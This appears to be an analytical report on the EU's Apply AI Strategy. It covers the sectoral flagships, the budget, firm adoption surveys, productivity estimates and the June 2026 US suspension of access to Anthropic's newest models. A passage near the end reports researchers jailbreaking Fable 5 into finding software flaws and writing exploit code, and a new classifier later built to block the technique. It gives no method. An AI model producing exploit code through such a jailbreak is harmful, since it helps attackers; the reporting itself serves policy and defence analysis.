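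| Energy | Models that forecast demand and balance the grid | From Q1 2026 |
| Climate and environment | An open-source model of the Earth system | From Q4 2025 |
| Agriculture and food | A platform for farming applications | Q1 2027 |
| Culture and media | News platforms that translate between languages | Q1 2027 |
| Public sector | A toolbox of reusable AI software | Q2 2026 |

The healthcare centres would use AI to find cancer and cardiovascular disease early, especially in places that are short of specialists. They would also measure how well each tool performs locally, because a model that reads scans well in one hospital can do worse in another with different scanners and patients. The centres would share this evidence with other hospitals to help them decide whether to adopt the tool. Data would come through the European Health Data Space, the EU's system for sharing health records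 across borders, and from EU collections of cancer images and genomes.

The Commission would set up the network, but national health systems run the hospitals and would have to do much of the work. The Commission names its Digital Europe Programme for 2025–2027 and a project called COMPASS-AI as sources of funding, but gives no budget for the centres and doesn't say how many there will be. A separate group of experts has until the end of 2027 to write guidelines on testing tools locally and monitoring them afterwards, so the centres could open six months before the guidelines are ready.

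Manufacturing is a larger target, with 2.2 million enterprises, 30 million workers and about 14% of EU GDP. The Commission planned to support models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for this sector by the end of 2026. The main obstacle is getting enough training data. A model that predicts machine breakdowns has to learn from past ones, and a well-run factory has few. Many factories together have enough, but competitors don't want to share their production records. The Commission proposes that "trusted third parties" pool the data, so that developers can train on all of it without exposing any company's secrets.

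The Commission also planned to fund "Acceleration Pipelines" by the same date. These projects would support a tool from the laboratory to the point where a factory can use it. Research groups and companies would develop the tools, and an existing EU test facility would help manufacturers get their AI-powered machines certified.

Arriving at an EU summit in Dublin in November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe could gain from AI by using data from its strong manufacturing industry, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026). This is plausible, since factory records are rarely on the public internet, where American developers could collect them. But manufacturers have to agree to share their data, and the Commission consulted few of them in its sectoral meetings. The annexes list two meetings on manufacturing, with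 about 15 and 10 experts, while two open meetings on transport drew about 900 participants.

### Small firms, skills and governance

The second part of the strategy deals with problems that all sectors share. To help small firms, the Commission relies on more than 250 European Digital Innovation Hubs, local advice centres that cover over 85% of EU regions. It has refocused them on AI and renamed them Experience Centres for AI. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, backed the strategy in January 2026 but called for swift, concrete action for small and growing firms (EESC's *Apply AI Strategy*, 2026). The hubs are a reasonable response because the Commission didn't have to spend two years building them.

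The Commission has made slower progress on skills. Two weeks before the strategy came out, the German and French employers' federations, BDI and MEDEF, argued in *AI meets industry* (2025) that the main barrier was a lack of people who could fit AI into daily work, rather than the technology. This is close to Ding's argument that a technology spreads through large numbers of competent engineers. The Commission's answer is an AI Skills Academy, with courses for particular sectors and jobs, and master's programmes for engineers who also know an industry. It was still developing the Academy in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

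This part of the strategy also includes a "Frontier AI Initiative", under which the Commission plans EU-wide competitions to develop open frontier models. The chosen projects get free time on public supercomputers, and public authorities, scientists and businesses can use the models. Free computing would help a European laboratory, but it covers only part of a frontier developer's costs. Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter of 2026 alone were about fifteen times the budget of the whole strategy.

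The third part is a "single governance mechanism". An Apply AI Alliance lets companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss obstacles with officials, and an AI Observatory is meant to measure the use of AI and its effects on jobs. National governments discuss the strategy in the AI Board, which already existed under the AI Act. None of this gives the Commission power over national policy. It "calls for" member states to align their AI strategies with the sectors in the Apply AI Strategy, but they can decline.

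### One billion euros

The Commission announced about €1 billion for the strategy, taken from existing programmes, mainly Horizon Europe (research), Digital Europe, EU4Health and Creative Europe. It had adopted the Digital Europe work programme in March 2025, half a year before the strategy. One public-sector flagship runs through a call in that programme, and the call will fund up to four pilot projects. Some of the €1 billion would therefore probably have gone to AI without the strategy.

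The annexes don't give budgets for individual actions. Splitting the money evenly over eleven sectors would give each about €91 million, which for manufacturing is €41 per enterprise in the EU. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission mostly wants to pay for shared models and test sites, and a shared model costs much the same to train however many enterprises use it. But each enterprise still has to buy software, connect its machines and train its staff. If that cost an average of €10,000 per enterprise, the total would be €22 billion, more than 240 times manufacturing's share.

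National governments and private investors would have to pay for nearly all of this. The Commission expects "important leverage effects", meaning that EU money will attract other money, but does not say how much it expects from either group. It planned to propose a target for public and private investment in AI after the Observatory had collected data. Governments can borrow for defence from SAFE, a €150 billion EU loan scheme that covers AI-powered equipment among many other things. By early 2026, the member states had approved plans worth €38 billion from eight countries, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring of EU-level recommendations 2025* (2026), a staff progress review.

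The strategy depends most on private spending, but it is doubtful that this money will follow. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors examined earlier EU plans for AI and found that the Commission had increased its own research spending without attracting much more private funding. The staff review points to the same weakness across all research and development. Governments and universities in the EU spend 0.72% of GDP on it, slightly more than the 0.64% in the United States. European businesses spent only 1.49% of GDP in 2024, while American businesses spent 2.70% in 2023.

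DIGITALEUROPE wants centres for putting AI to work in industry, with dedicated EU funding, tax incentives and coordinated public procurement. The Commission can't offer tax breaks by itself, because national governments control most taxes. A large new fund would have to wait for the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission aims to double Horizon Europe's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year, according to eeNews Europe's *European Commission launches new AI strategies for science and industry*, but a significant part of that is for scientific research.

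### Delivery by late 2026

By late 2026, the Commission had mainly opened funding calls and set up forums. A year after the Action Plan, it reported dozens of calls worth up to €1 billion, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission's announcement, reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, describes the money as "already earmarked". Before that money produces a working tool in a hospital, applicants have to bid, the Commission has to choose among them, and the winners have to build the tool.

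The Apply AI Alliance and a help desk for questions about the AI Act were running. The European Commission's *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action Plan* explains that the Commission was still working on a step-by-step guide for the public sector to accompany the toolbox. The Commission also listed the screening centres among its initiatives, though they were not due until 2027.

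The annexes contain 28 flagships for the eleven sectors. Of these, 21 have a target date in 2026 or earlier, including nine in the last quarter of 2026. Nearly 1,000 people were due to attend a summit in Brussels on November 17 to mark the strategy's first year. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe's AI innovation and uptake*, does not include the number of flagships that were on schedule.

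The staff review, which covers June 2025 to April 2026, is the closest thing to an official assessment. It rates 42 groups of recommendations on digital policy. The five on AI computing, small firms and the uptake of advanced technologies all received "notable progress", the second-highest of four grades. But the staff graded policy steps such as new laws, funding and strategies, so publishing a strategy could count as progress. The Commission was also assessing its own work. Even so, its staff found a "clear imbalance" between what the EU had set up and what national governments had carried out, and made national delivery the priority for 2026 and 2027.

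In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He was due to report in March 2027 but delivered a first version on November 30 because AI was advancing quickly, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

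Snabe's list of priority sectors is shorter than the Commission's. He keeps health, transport, agriculture and food, defence and space, manufacturing, and robotics. He leaves out energy, climate, telecoms, culture and the public sector, though he treats energy as part of the infrastructure that AI needs. Splitting €1 billion six ways would still give each sector only €167 million. Snabe also proposes ten initiatives with goals for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months, and wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity. Von der Leyen welcomed the report and wants European innovation to reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months". The Commission will review his recommendations and take stock of progress in March 2027, according to CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026).

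### Fast adoption or European suppliers

The Commission wants organisations to adopt AI quickly, but it also wants them to choose European products. On its web page, it sums this up as "buy European" and puts most weight on purchases by public bodies and on open-source products. It argues that public contracts help European start-ups grow and that foreign powers could "weaponise" Europe's dependence on their technology. It wrote this eight months before the United States interrupted access to its leading models.

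These aims conflict when the best product is foreign. Mistral's Large 4 is well behind the best American models, so a ministry that insists on a European model may have to accept worse results or wait for European models to improve. If it chooses an American model, it may organise its work around a supplier it can't rely on. The Commission also writes that small firms need "impartial advice" on AI, yet it expects the Experience Centres to promote European solutions, and an adviser can't do both for a firm that would be better off with an American product.

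The Commission also doesn't define which products count as European. A Munich company could sell software that runs on an American model. Buying from it would support a European business, but the customer would still lose the service if the US government cut off access to the model.

The Commission partly avoids the conflict by keeping the preference voluntary and focusing on specialised uses. European companies can train the fairly small models that detect crop disease or balance an electricity grid, and a customer may lose nothing by choosing them. The conflict is sharpest for general-purpose assistants in government offices, where the Commission wants to use "primarily European-made and open-source" models. If a ministry followed Leicht's advice to buy software that works with models from several companies, it could start with the best model available and move to a European one when it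 was good enough.

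## Adoption and productivity results in the EU, Singapore and the UAE

The Commission's figure of 13.5% of EU firms using AI was for 2024. On December 11, 2025, two months after the strategy came out, the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, put the share for 2025 at 20%, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The strategy can't explain the increase, because most firms had answered the survey before the strategy came out.

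### How many European firms use AI

The share was 7.7% in 2021 and about 8% in 2023, so nearly all the growth came in the next two years. Eurostat's figure for 2025 is the latest for the whole EU, but some national statistics offices have published results for 2026. In Germany the share rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland it rose 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Latvia it rose from 12.2% to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Each country's share was 1.4 to 1.5 times its 2025 level. If the EU's share grew at the same rate, it would be 28–30% in 2026.

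AI use varies widely between EU countries. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, about eight times the 5.2% share in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Adoption also rises with firm size. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), which collects Eurostat's figures, reports that 41% of large firms, 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small firms (those with 10 to 49 employees) used AI in 2024. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country examined.

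Adoption also varies by industry in Finland, one of Europe's leading countries in AI use. Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), the Finnish-language version of the country's release, gives adoption rates of 96% for publishing, telecoms and IT services, 71% for wholesale trade and 32% for construction.

Eurostat's survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, as well as farming, finance and public administration. Eurostat gives firms a list of technologies, such as software that analyses text or recognises images, and counts a firm as using AI if it uses at least one. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, which 11.8% of firms did. A manager who doesn't know that staff use chatbots on their own accounts will probably answer no.

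Other surveys measure AI use differently and get very different results. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, analysed a December 2025 survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. The survey counted any use of AI, including experiments. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used a European Investment Bank (EIB) survey that asks about big data analytics as well as AI. A Eurobarometer poll, described in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), included software that helps managers schedule and monitor work.

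| Survey | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | At least one listed AI technology | 20% |
| EIB, in Aldasoro and colleagues | Big data analytics and AI | 24% of small firms, 45% of large |
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | AI or "algorithmic management" | 42% of small to mid-sized firms |
| Euro area survey, 2025 | Any use, including experiments | About 70% |
| Euro area survey, 2025 | Use the firm calls "significant" | 7% |

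Romania's AI adoption rate is 5.2% based on Eurostat's survey question and 22% based on the EIB's, so comparisons between countries mean little unless the figures are based on the same question.

The 7% share of significant users is probably the best indicator of economic effects, and it varies surprisingly little with firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 87% report some use, against 60% of the smallest firms, but significant users make up 7–8% of every size class. Most large firms have therefore not got much further than trying AI out. In Finland, where 55% of firms use AI, only 27% have written down any instructions or practices for it.

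Non-users and light users most often name a lack of skills as the obstacle, which supports the employers' federations that asked the Commission for help with training. Telling firms about their competitors' AI investment may also encourage adoption, at lower cost than training. Ferrando and colleagues report a randomised trial in which some firms learned what share of their domestic competitors had invested in AI. About 80% of firms had guessed too low, by 18 percentage points on average. Those that learned the true figure raised the share of investment they planned to put into AI by nearly two percentage points.

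### Singapore, the UAE and the United States

An official survey by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority found that 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024, up from 4.2% a year earlier, and that 62.5% of larger firms did. In the EU, 11% of small firms and 21% of medium-sized firms used AI in 2024. The authority defines firm sizes differently from Eurostat, but Singapore's smaller firms seem to have been roughly level with the EU's, while its large companies were ahead.

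The best-known figure for the UAE comes from Microsoft and covers people rather than firms. In January 2026 the company estimated that 64% of working-age people in the UAE had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 61% in Singapore, 44% in France and 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th. Microsoft starts from activity on devices that run its own software, then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. It can't directly measure most use on other systems, and it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. Microsoft also sells AI, so it has an interest in telling governments that they are ahead or behind.

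Anthropic's usage data show a smaller gap between Singapore and the United States than Microsoft's figures, in which Singapore's rate was more than double the American one. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, and the United States 3.6 times as much. Anthropic's data cover only its own customers, who are disproportionately programmers, and the company infers their locations from their internet connections.

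Around the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms told the US Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Denmark's share is 42%, but the Bureau's figure includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less. The American share had been about 10% a few months earlier, and it jumped when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services. A study by Yotzov and colleagues, which Ferrando and colleagues cite, found some use of AI in about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which matches the share in the euro area.

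Countries without a frontier developer can therefore lead in how many people and firms use AI, and Singapore and the UAE almost certainly do. There is much less evidence that they lead in how deeply firms rebuild their work around AI, which is the source of growth in Ding's theory. Europe may well be behind on this. Digital investment made up about 13% of all investment in the euro area in 2025, compared with 27% in the United States, according to Ferrando and colleagues.

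### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated what this use could be worth to Europe. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, took a method that Acemoglu had developed for the United States, which multiplies three numbers:

1. **Exposure:** the share of tasks, weighted by wages, that AI can do or help with. Acemoglu used 19.9%.
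2. **Adoption:** the share of those tasks in which AI costs less than it saves. Acemoglu used 23%.
3. **Saving:** the fall in the total cost of a task when a firm uses AI for it. Acemoglu used 15%.

The product, 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.15, is a rise of about 0.7% in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Misch and colleagues repeated the calculation for 31 European countries. They lowered average adoption to 18%, because European wages are lower than American ones and firms gain less by saving labour. But they also chose a more optimistic measure of what AI can do, and this outweighed the first change. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.1% over five years. In an economy the size of the EU's, that would be worth roughly €200 billion a year by the end of the period. (The 18% is a share of tasks and has nothing to do with Eurostat's 20%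 of firms.)

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Across 44 scenarios, Norway's gain ranges from almost nothing to 5.1%. In the preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2%, more than four times as much as Romania, because finance is a larger part of its economy and its wages are higher. AI could therefore make Europe's poorer countries catch up more slowly. If running AI became much cheaper, adoption could reach 80% of exposed tasks, and the European gain would be closer to 4%.

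Misch and colleagues also estimate that the AI Act, privacy laws and occupational licensing rules could together cut the gain by more than 30%, with the AI Act alone responsible for about 15%. These estimates assume that rules halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply. The economists did not observe any firm giving up AI because of a rule, so opponents of regulation could easily misuse the numbers. *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) kept the 1.1% figure and argued that larger gains depend on a deeper single market and on adjusting regulation as AI develops.

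Economists at the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, started from the same framework and got larger estimates. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. At the Italian rates, labour productivity would be 1% to 4% higher after five years than without AI.

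They differ from the IMF economists mainly in three choices. They assume that AI makes workers 30% more productive at the tasks it helps with, the average result of three precisely measured experiments. They assume that adoption follows the S-shaped path of earlier technologies, either slowly like electricity or quickly like mobile phones, so that between 30% and 60% of German firms use AI in their core work by 2034. And they measure output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Misch and colleagues, by contrast, hold both adoption and AI's abilities constant for five years.

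Both teams based their preferred or baseline exposure figures on what language models could do in 2023. Models have since improved so much that the lower estimates are probably too low, but only if firms change how they work.

The OECD's estimates fit poorly with the Commission's emphasis on manufacturing. The OECD estimates that AI can help with 50–80% of tasks in finance, IT and professional services, but only 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. The five industries most exposed to AI make up about a quarter of the American economy and about 15% of Germany's and Italy's. On these figures, Europe's industrial strength reduces its gain from AI, unless new tools let AI help with more factory tasks.

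### Evidence from firms

Aldasoro and colleagues, from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, studied AI adoption and productivity in about 12,000 European firms. Well-run firms are more likely both to adopt AI and to be productive, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would be misleading. The researchers instead matched each European firm with American firms of the same industry and size and with similar investment, management and finance, then used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's. A European firm's managers can't affect how many American firms use AI, so this method removes much of the effect of good management.

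The economists found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. Firms did not cut jobs, and output per worker rose because they invested more capital. Medium-sized and large firms gained most. A boom in one industry on both sides of the Atlantic could bias the estimate by raising AI use and productivity together, although the economists control for industry and year. The survey question includes big data analytics, so the 4% does not measure the effect of chatbots alone.

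Between 2021 and 2025 the share of EU firms using AI rose by about 12 percentage points. If every new user became 4% more productive, and all firms were the same size, output per worker across the economy would have risen by roughly 0.5% in four years, a gain small enough for ordinary fluctuations in national statistics to hide. Raising the share of firms using AI from 20% to Finland's 55% would add another 1.4%, slightly more than the IMF economists expect. The calculation may overstate the gain because it leaves out competition, and a firm may grow partly by taking customers from a rival.

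Ferrando and colleagues, in contrast, found that AI users in their survey were no more productive on average than non-users. The exception was firms in IT and research, where even light users were more likely to report gains. The two results are compatible because Ferrando and colleagues measured productivity roughly, inferring it from whether firms said their turnover and staff had grown, and because many of their users were only experimenting. Colajanni found a positive link between AI use and productivity across Europe from 2021 to 2025, strongest for image recognition and process automation, but this correlation can't show which caused the other.

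The EU is probably gaining from AI, but the gains aren't yet visible in its growth figures. The best evidence is for larger firms that also invested in software, data and training. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* stresses this additional spending, which a chatbot subscription doesn't include.

### Where one euro goes

Suppose a Spanish insurer pays a European company €1 for software that drafts replies to customers, and the software runs on an American model. The table shows where the money goes, in cents. The amount each supplier "keeps" covers its own staff, buildings, electricity and profit.

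| Supplier | Receives | Keeps | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company, Europe | 100 | 50 | Guess |
| Model developer, US | 50 | 17 | Guess |
| Cloud company, US | 33 | 17 | Guess |
| Chip designer, US | 16 | 12 | Measured: Nvidia's gross margin is about 75% |
| Chip and memory makers, mainly Asia | 4 | 4 | What remains |

Company accounts support only parts of this breakdown. Nvidia publishes its margin. Anthropic's third-quarter loss implies that it passes on or uses up everything it receives, but the table's split between the two is an assumption. The application company's share is the least certain number, because these companies are mostly private and their products vary. A company that adds a thin layer to someone else's model may keep 20 cents, while one that makes specialised medical software may keep 80.

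Europe's share depends almost entirely on that guess. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gets less than one cent from the last row. If the insurer subscribed directly to an American chatbot, Europe would keep little beyond ASML's share and whatever the cloud company spent on European data centres. This is a good argument for supporting European application companies, which need far less money than a frontier developer.

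But the euro is only the price of the AI and doesn't include the gain from using it. If that gain is the 1.1% that the IMF economists expect, Norvia would still be €7 billion a year better off after paying its AI suppliers.

In Europe, employees and owners seem to be gaining more from AI than customers. Aldasoro and colleagues found higher wages in firms that adopt AI. Ferrando and colleagues found no sign that firms using AI planned to cut prices, and significant users expected to raise theirs by 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. The larger increases could reflect better products or little competition.

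### Whether heavy use brings influence

A country that spends heavily on AI might also expect developers to listen to it. This would count as influence over safety only if a developer changed how it tests, secures or releases its models to keep that country's business.

When OpenAI announced an office in Singapore in October 2024, it noted that Singaporeans were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT per person. It also promised to help fund data sets in Southeast Asian languages. Singapore benefited from its heavy use of ChatGPT, but OpenAI would have wanted to serve a growing market anyway, and neither the office nor the funding changed a safety practice.

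Italy gained more influence with much less AI use. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. This was level 3 influence, but it concerned privacy and children's access rather than catastrophic risks. At the time only about 5% of Italian firms used AI, which was below the EU average. The authority relied on EU privacy law and its power to keep a product off the market.

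Neither case shows a developer changing a safety practice because a country used its models heavily, and such a case would probably be unusual, given the sums involved. A country of Singapore's size would pay Anthropic around €125 million a year on the assumptions used for Norvia. Even if it used AI five times as heavily, it would provide only about 1% of the company's revenue. A safety demand that delayed a model worldwide could easily cost Anthropic more than losing all its revenue from that country. The EU's proportional share would be about €4.5 billion, or 8% of revenue, and somewhat more because Anthropic doesn't sell in China. That is enough to matter to Anthropic, but it comes from the size of the EU's economy rather than unusually heavy use.

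Heavy use also makes a government's threat to stop using a model less believable. A hospital that has organised its work around the model would suffer if the government banned it, and the developer knows this. Switching to a competitor is easier than giving up AI, but it only helps if the competitor has better safety practices. Governments could write a safety requirement, such as an independent test before release, into all their AI contracts and buy only from developers that meet it. This would work only if several large buyers required the same test and at least one frontier developer wanted the contracts enough to agree.

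## The 2026 interruption of access to US models, and European plans to build

Spending heavily on foreign AI gives a country little say over the companies that make it and doesn't guarantee that the country can keep using their models. Governments that had chosen to import AI faced the first serious test of that choice on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. The public regained access to one of them only on July 1.

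### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but decided not to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws that let an attacker break in, and at writing code to exploit them. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

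The US government was already trying to influence who could use the model. That spring, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access, but the White House objected over security and computing capacity, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports.

On June 2, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion of access, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries, and NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

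A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that send risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

### Who lost access in June

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from rival states, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban extended to the company's own foreign employees. Taken literally, the ban applied to a French engineer in Boston but not to an American in Paris.

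The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Accounts of the episode differ because some describe the order and others the shutdown. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) refers to an "Americans-only" order that locked Europeans out, which is accurate for the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that Americans were locked out too.

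According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, US officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely while they assessed the danger. If so, the government may not have been targeting foreigners. It may have used export controls because they were a convenient legal tool, and allied countries were affected because those controls apply by nationality.

The danger was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities when tested on the same material, and that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model could write the exploit. Anthropic had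 an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a model worldwide over something that users could do with other models.

### How access returned

Britain asked for an exemption, but City AM reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. US administration officials indicated they would rather lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies. The European Commission complained that export controls should not be discriminatory. EU and American officials also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, under which approved countries would keep their access, but Washington made no commitment, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. European leaders then met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France, but they did not discuss the order there,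 according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

The decisive talks were between Anthropic and the US Commerce Department. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all American (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

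Anthropic made concessions to end the order. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often than before. It also promised government testers earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside them and computing capacity for their research. This is level 4 of the four levels of influence, because Anthropic had publicly objected to the order but still made its product less convenient for paying customers. The US government achieved this in 18 days. Britain and the EU, which were asking for something Anthropic also wanted, got no further than level 1.

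OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. The administration asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, the first request of this kind before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and "global partners". General release was set for July 9, less than two weeks later, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

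OpenAI's delay affected American customers as well as foreign ones. It followed a request rather than an order, so a foreign government could not have challenged it in court or found it in a published rule. An executive order of June 2 already asked developers to submit models for government testing for 30 days before release, and a wait of a few weeks could become normal.

### Which governments got access first

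Britain was well ahead of other foreign governments. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was among the first organisations outside the United States to try Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In mid-April Anthropic said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

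Japan had to wait until June for access to Anthropic's Mythos. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the country's three largest banks made their case for access to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May, and that the Japanese government had asked Washington to grant it. The June 2 expansion of access included the Japanese government and several financial institutions, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Australian security agencies gained access at about the same time.

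The EU took longest. Anthropic and the Commission held four or five meetings after April without agreeing, and Commission officials eventually flew to San Francisco. Anthropic made its offer after a meeting there on May 29, but the two sides still had to settle the terms. They had not yet agreed how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

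The EU lost an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos, though Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes it as losing access itself, days after the offer. An official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On September 10 the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

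Britain probably got access first because its skilled testers were useful to Anthropic. Japan could offer only goodwill and business, and it asked the US government for help. The EU is a much larger market than either, but it is also a regulator, and RUSI notes that this makes developers reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access.

The Commission tried to use its legal position to get access. While Anthropic was withholding it, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission would secure access if needed once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic made its offer in May, so those powers can at most have helped to settle the terms, even though ENISA got access a month after they began. Competition may have helped as much as the law. OpenAI had already offered the Commission one of its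 models, and ENISA had OpenAI's newest one, GPT-6 Astra, before it had Mythos 5. In either case, Anthropic changed who could use a model, not how it built or secured it.

Britain's lead proved fragile. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first letting the AI Security Institute test it, though similar American organisations had been able to. This was the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a wider protectionist trend among American companies. Anthropic had given no public explanation, and the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, so the decision may reflect one company's choice more than American policy.

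### Which uses the cut-off exposed

Most people who used AI at work lost very little. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for a hospital or tax office to reorganise anything around it. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models all kept working. A Belgian accountant who had tried Fable 5 on Wednesday could go back to Opus 4.8 on Saturday and probably get nearly the same results.

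Cyber defence was much more exposed. In most work a slightly worse model gives slightly worse results, but defenders are competing with attackers, and without the better model they leave unfixed any flaw that only it can find. Dozens of security experts, including staff at Nvidia, Zoom and Mercedes-Benz, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions for this reason. On June 26 approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back, but their foreign counterparts didn't. Australian agencies were still waiting in early July, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos*.

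Substitutes existed, but none was as good. OpenAI's competing security programme, Daybreak, was also American. The French bank BNP Paribas and Mistral had begun work on a European alternative during the spring, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the simple flaws described in Amazon's report, but this is much easier than matching Mythos 5 on difficult ones.

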